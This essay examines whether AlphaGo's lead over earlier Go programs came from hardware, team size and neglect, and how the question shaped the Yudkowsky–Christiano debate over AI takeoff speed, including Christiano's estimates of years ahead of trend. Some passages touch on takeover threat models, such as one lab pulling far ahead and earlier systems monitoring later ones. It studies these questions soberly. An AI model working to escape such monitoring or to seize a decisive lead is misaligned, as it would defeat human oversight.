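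No single percentage can describe how much of AlphaGo's lead came from hardware. DeepMind measured how AlphaGo's strength changed with hardware, but Crazy Stone has only one rating, on one machine. Working out how much of the lead would remain on equal hardware requires the same measurements for Crazy Stone, and the answer might be quite different on a laptop and on a cluster. Since Crazy Stone couldn't use GPUs, it also isn't clear what would count as equal hardware.

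*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the same objection to forecasts of AI progress. Economists often model an AI system's capability as the quality of its algorithms multiplied by its training compute, so that doubling either one doubles the result. The paper rejects this model and treats the evidence against it as conclusive, though Gundlach and colleagues' small experiments can't support so strong a claim. It also considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to take advantage of them, so even a sudden leap in algorithms brings limited gains until the hardware catches up. AlphaGo's playing hardware had a similar effect in the scaling study, where the same networks led Crazy Stone by 252 points on one GPU and by 809 on two.

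## How was the argument used in the debate over takeoff speed?

AI researchers disagree about takeoff speed, or how quickly and abruptly AI will go from modest to transformative capability. AlphaGo matters to them because one lab suddenly built a Go program much stronger than all the others. If a lab did the same with general AI, nobody else would have a comparable system, and nobody would have had practice at controlling one.

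*Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), a LessWrong post, defines a continuous takeoff as one in which powerful AI develops roughly as past progress would predict, with no single project getting far ahead of every earlier one. Such progress can still be fast. In 2014, GANs (a kind of image-generating neural network) produced crude black-and-white faces, and by late 2018 their faces were nearly photorealistic, but this came from many small improvements and more computing power. The post argues that if AI develops this way, people can deal with many failures as they come up, because each system is only slightly better than the ones already monitoring it. If one system leaps ahead, its developers have to get its values right the first time.

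### Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky had debated the economist Robin Hanson in 2008 about whether a small project could suddenly overtake the rest of the world, a scenario they called "foom". In 2016 Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo as support for his side. Hanson replied that year and did not dispute that AlphaGo was a jump.

Hanson argued that a small, secretive team can sometimes improve one product a great deal with a single innovation. Nations grow much more steadily, because their output combines the work of a great many teams that borrow from each other. He thought a general AI would need to be competent at almost every mental task that matters to an economy, so its development should look more like the growth of a nation. A Go program is narrower and closer to an ordinary software product, where an occasional large gain is not unusual. He invited anyone who thought AI software was different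 to collect data on software projects to show that it was.

Hanson's reply holds even if Brundage was wrong about Go, but it assumes that general ability has to be assembled from many separate innovations. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky presented AlphaGo Zero as evidence against this assumption, because the program had discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and played better as a result. He argued that, on Hanson's view, a single lab shouldn't be able to pull far ahead, because it would depend on components developed across the market. AlphaGo Zero was much simpler than that. Yudkowsky admitted that the speed of the gains had surprised him too, and that he would have lost money betting against them.

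He suggested that nobody else could simply build AlphaGo Zero either because Google's TPUs weren't generally available or because DeepMind had unusual expertise in using existing ideas. The first is the kind of hardware explanation Brundage had offered for the original AlphaGo, and the second is close to his point about the team. By 2019, though, Facebook, the volunteers behind Leela Zero, and Wu all had strong programs built on similar methods. A lead of a year or two could still matter if the system were a general AI.

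### Who cited Brundage?

Some people made Brundage's argument without naming him. In May 2016, Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* why Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, was about to make AI risk a priority. He included AlphaGo in a list of impressive recent results, but called it "debatable" whether AlphaGo's performance was surprising or a major leap given the investment and hardware involved.

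Karnofsky also applied the point about effort to the future, worrying that experts asked to predict AI progress might extend the past trend without accounting for how much more interest and funding the field was now attracting. Adjusting for effort therefore makes AlphaGo less surprising, and it implies faster future progress than the old trend suggests. Despite doubts about AlphaGo, Karnofsky thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI as transformative as the industrial revolution would be developed within 20 years.

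In the comments on *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, a reader asked whether Go programs had improved as gradually as GANs, since AlphaGo looked much more like one project leaping far ahead. Someone replied by quoting two long paragraphs from Brundage's post and linking to some scepticism from Yudkowsky on Twitter. The quotation included Brundage's statement that it isn't obvious whether AlphaGo left the adjusted trend, so the reply didn't overstate his position as a claim that AlphaGo was on trend.

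### Was Go a neglected problem?

Another commenter in that thread took the argument about effort further. This commenter thought AlphaGo probably was a discontinuity in Go, and guessed that DeepMind had caused it by investing far more money than anyone else. On this view, economically useful systems attract many investors, so the gap between the best-funded project and the next should be smaller, and AlphaGo would be weak evidence about general AI.

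This goes beyond Brundage, who said that a large effort made AlphaGo less surprising, but not that future large efforts would be evenly matched. The conclusion also depends on which problem counts as neglected. A reader replied that very few groups were explicitly aiming at general AI either, and that DeepMind was by far the best funded of them. The reader argued that if general AI was much nearer than most people thought, it might arrive while only one group was seriously trying, as in Go. But the reader found this fairly implausible, because it would require a jump in capability so sharp that nobody could detect it beforehand. Several very large companies now openly pursue general AI, so the reply is also out of date.

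AI could still jump suddenly despite heavy investment in the industry. A commenter on Yudkowsky's AlphaGo Zero essay suggested that companies might compete over a fairly shallow kind of intelligence that they can sell, while few people work on a deeper kind because it is worth little until it is nearly finished. Progress on the deeper kind could then still be sudden. This is possible, but AlphaGo shows only that a neglected problem can yield quickly to a serious effort. Supporting the commenter's argument would also take evidence that the route to general AI will be neglected.

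Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, became the best-known defender of the argument from neglect. In 2018 he had predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year, so that people would see very powerful AI coming. In 2021 he debated this with Yudkowsky in a series of written conversations. In one, published with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he said that rapid progress at Go had been possible because there was "extremely little investment in playing better go". He added that even the first AlphaGo had taken much more engineering effort than any earlier Go program, so it was no surprise that this prototype won.

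Christiano distinguished innovations from industries. An innovation starts small, often with a few people working on something others ignore, and it can improve suddenly. By the time a technology has large effects on the world, many people are working on it and progress is more predictable. He thought deep learning was already becoming an industry, with companies raising tens of billions of dollars and new ideas increasingly helping no more than a modest increase in model size would.

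Christiano offered chess as a comparison, because programmers had put more work into it and kept better records. He asked Yudkowsky whether neural networks had produced a noticeable jump in the ratings of chess programs. Yudkowsky expected a bump but said he had no strong opinion. Christiano didn't know the full effect either, because his data included only the first version of a program with neural-network evaluation. Chess is a useful check on the argument from neglect, but it doesn't prove that a busy field improves smoothly, since the 2007 jump in chess ratings was worth about five years of progress.

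Yudkowsky doubted that investment in AI would arrive early enough to make progress smooth, since even heavily traded markets can react late. His example was Evergrande, an indebted Chinese property company. Shares linked to it were swinging sharply during the debate, weeks after he had read about its troubles. This is a fair objection to assuming that investors have perfect foresight, but Christiano only needs enough competing projects to keep any one of them from getting far ahead, even if all of them are late.

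In a later conversation, Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021) discussed EfficientZero, a program that learned Atari games from very little play. Yudkowsky thought the result, if true, would falsify Christiano's view in an area close to general AI where DeepMind had already made a substantial effort. This is a better kind of test than AlphaGo, because neglect could not easily explain a large jump there.

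### Christiano's estimate

Christiano also tried to calculate how far ahead of schedule DeepMind's programs had been. His first calculation, for the version that beat Fan Hui, went as follows:

1. Go programs had gained about one stone a year since 1980, and had reached 4 or 5 dan by 2012.
2. DeepMind's ratings put AlphaGo 4 to 5 stones higher, four years later by his count.
3. About one of those stones came from more playing compute.
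4. The old trend predicted a gain of four stones, so AlphaGo was close to schedule.

Christiano thought the same program could have become superhuman with still more hardware, because the best human players were only one or two stones above it. He also said that AlphaGo was roughly on trend, a question Brundage had left open.

Christiano's figures fit the scaling study. DeepMind treated 230 Elo points as equal to one stone. AlphaGo led Crazy Stone by 961 points, or 4.2 stones, on eight GPUs and by 1,211 points, or 5.3 stones, on 176. The difference is about one stone, which matches Christiano's allowance for hardware. That allowance covers the step from one large machine to a cluster, but not the large machine's eight GPUs, which Crazy Stone did not use.

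The original comparison also subtracts hardware from AlphaGo's gain but not from the earlier trend of one stone a year, about half of which came from faster computers. If the one stone subtracted covers everything hardware contributed, AlphaGo's algorithms gained three or four stones in a period when algorithms would normally have gained two, which puts AlphaGo two to four years ahead. The comparison is fair only if that stone covers just the hardware gain beyond what programs normally got from faster computers each year.

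Starting the comparison in 2012 matters even more, because it spreads AlphaGo's gain over four years in which the established programs stayed at about 5 dan. Compared with the programs of 2015, AlphaGo made the whole gain at once.

Christiano then considered DeepMind's later work, because the first AlphaGo was a prototype that was still improving rapidly. He called the later program AlphaZero, though the graph he used comes from the 2017 paper on AlphaGo Zero. He first estimated that this program was about 8 stones stronger than AlphaGo, which put it 7 to 10 stones ahead of trend. He attributed 3 of those stones to computing power and estimated that the program was about 6 years ahead of schedule.

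Shortly afterwards he redid the calculation in Elo points. The program was about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs, and he put earlier progress at about 200 points a year, so the gap represented 16 years of progress. Only five years had passed, which made the program 11 years early. But at least two of those years came from playing hardware, and ratings based on games against closely related programs tend to exaggerate gaps at the top. Adjusting for both reduced the estimate to 7 to 9 years. In a later note, his best guess was "probably 10 years ahead". He gave no further arithmetic, and agreed that this was a lot more than 5.

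The table shows both calculations for each starting point, after his allowances for hardware. The 2015 rows assume that the older programs had not improved since 2012, and their server ranks had barely improved.

| DeepMind program | Compared with programs of | Assumed earlier pace | Years of progress | Years elapsed | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan Hui version | 2012 | 1 stone a year | 3–4 | 4 | 0–1 behind |
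| Fan Hui version | 2015 | 1 stone a year | 3–4 | 0 | 3–4 |
| Fan Hui version | 2015 | 1 stone in 4 years | 12–16 | 0 | 12–16 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2012 | 200 Elo a year | 14 | 5 | 9 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2015 | 200 Elo a year | 14 | 2 | 12 |

Starting the comparison in 2012 shows whether Go programs were about as strong as the old trend implied, while starting it in 2015 shows how far DeepMind had pulled ahead of everyone else. The definition in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* treats these as the same thing, but the first AlphaGo was both near the long-run trend and far ahead of its rivals. The lead over rivals is the more relevant measure for someone worried about a single lab gaining control of a powerful technology.

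Even Christiano's own best guess, ten years of progress, is large by historical standards. AI Impacts found that jumps of more than ten years were rare in any technology, and it had seen no convincing argument that AI was especially likely to produce one. DeepMind's ten years came from a series of programs over about two years, so they don't count as a single jump in quite the same sense. But Christiano conceded that if AI became better at improving AI the way DeepMind's programs became better at Go, it would happen extremely fast. His case for a gradual takeoff therefore depends much more on Go having been neglected than on AlphaGo having been on trend.

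### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky was suspicious of measuring progress in handicap stones. He said Elo was the obvious measure, and that someone could have picked another in hindsight to make the jump look predictable. He wondered what the history of chess would look like if measured in pawn handicaps. He thought going from 5-dan amateur to 9-dan professional in four years was an enormous leap, and he doubted that the programs had been 5 dan under normal playing conditions.

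Christiano replied that by "stone" he meant a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph showing progress of one stone a year predated AlphaGo. The graph, at least, was therefore not a product of hindsight. But Yudkowsky was right that the units mattered. A lead of 3,200 points equals 14 years of progress at one 230-point stone a year, and 16 years at 200 points a year. This difference accounts for two of the three years between Christiano's first answer of 6 and the top of his revised range. The third comes from deducting two years for hardware instead of three.

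Yudkowsky's other objection does not depend on any unit. A week earlier, in a discussion with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), he had argued that AlphaGo contained very little new technology "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". Almost everything in it had precursors, he said, but they would not have formed a smooth line on a graph of playing strength. He thought people could always look back at an invention's history and find something continuous in it. For example, the Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but the prototypes were not working aeroplanes that flew 80% slower.

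Brundage's account of AlphaGo fits this objection well. If DeepMind got its lead by applying mostly familiar methods with more hardware and a larger team, then performance can jump suddenly without a similar jump in ideas. Christiano would answer that someone would have made that effort earlier if playing Go had been valuable. The two sides disagree about whether any cheap opportunities like this will remain when AI becomes powerful enough to matter, and evidence from Go can't settle that.

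### How surprising was AlphaGo?

Yudkowsky also argued that AlphaGo should have surprised anyone with Christiano's views, which Christiano denied. As part of his evidence, Yudkowsky recalled that superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, had given AlphaGo only a 20% chance of beating Lee Sedol. Readers found that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open had put its chances at 65% the day before the first game, and that another site, Metaculus, had put them at 64%. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only superforecasters, not everyone who used the sites.

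By then the Fan Hui result was public, so those numbers don't measure what people expected before it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had written in 2014 that programs were gaining about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade. But a 5-dan program was only four or five stones below the top professionals. At Bostrom's rate, it would have closed that gap in about half the time he gave, so at least some of the surprise came from misjudging how far behind programs were.

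In 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander summarised the dispute in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. He wrote that AlphaGo "really was a discontinuous improvement on previous Go engines", but did not discuss hardware or the choice of baseline. He reported Christiano's answer that too few people had been interested in AI to fill in the gaps, and that Christiano expected far fewer jumps like AlphaGo in a world that invested trillions of dollars in AI.

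Alexander also quoted a comment by the writer Gwern, who objected to explaining AlphaGo by a trend. Progress with Monte Carlo tree search had stagnated, and five years after AlphaGo, programs that relied on it alone still could not approach human champions. Gwern described technological progress as a stack of S-shaped curves, one for each method, so the overall trend continues only if somebody finds a new method when the old one levels off. This is a good reason not to assume that the stone-a-year trend would have continued without DeepMind. Christiano can accept all of this and still expect that, in a well-funded field, somebody will usually find the next method in time.

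Another reader of Alexander's post pointed out that AlphaGo's progress may have been gradual inside DeepMind and looked sudden only from outside. That would help only DeepMind's staff to prepare. DeepMind kept the Fan Hui match quiet for more than three months.

The argument resumed in 2025, when readers of an essay from Yudkowsky's institute disagreed over how good Go programs had been before AlphaGo. One cited an account by Alexander that begins in 1997, when the best program beat an 11-year-old with a head start of 11 stones, and skips to September 2015, when no program had yet beaten a professional on even terms. Another reader objected that this left out the years from 2011 to 2015, when programs were about as strong as very good amateurs. This reader thought that by 2014 programs were already useful training partners for people trying to turn professional, and that stronger ones would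 have come sooner, and more gradually, if there had been much money in them.

Restoring those years corrects the impression that programs went from children's level to world champion in one step. It also adds a period when they barely improved, which makes AlphaGo's lead look larger when measured in years.
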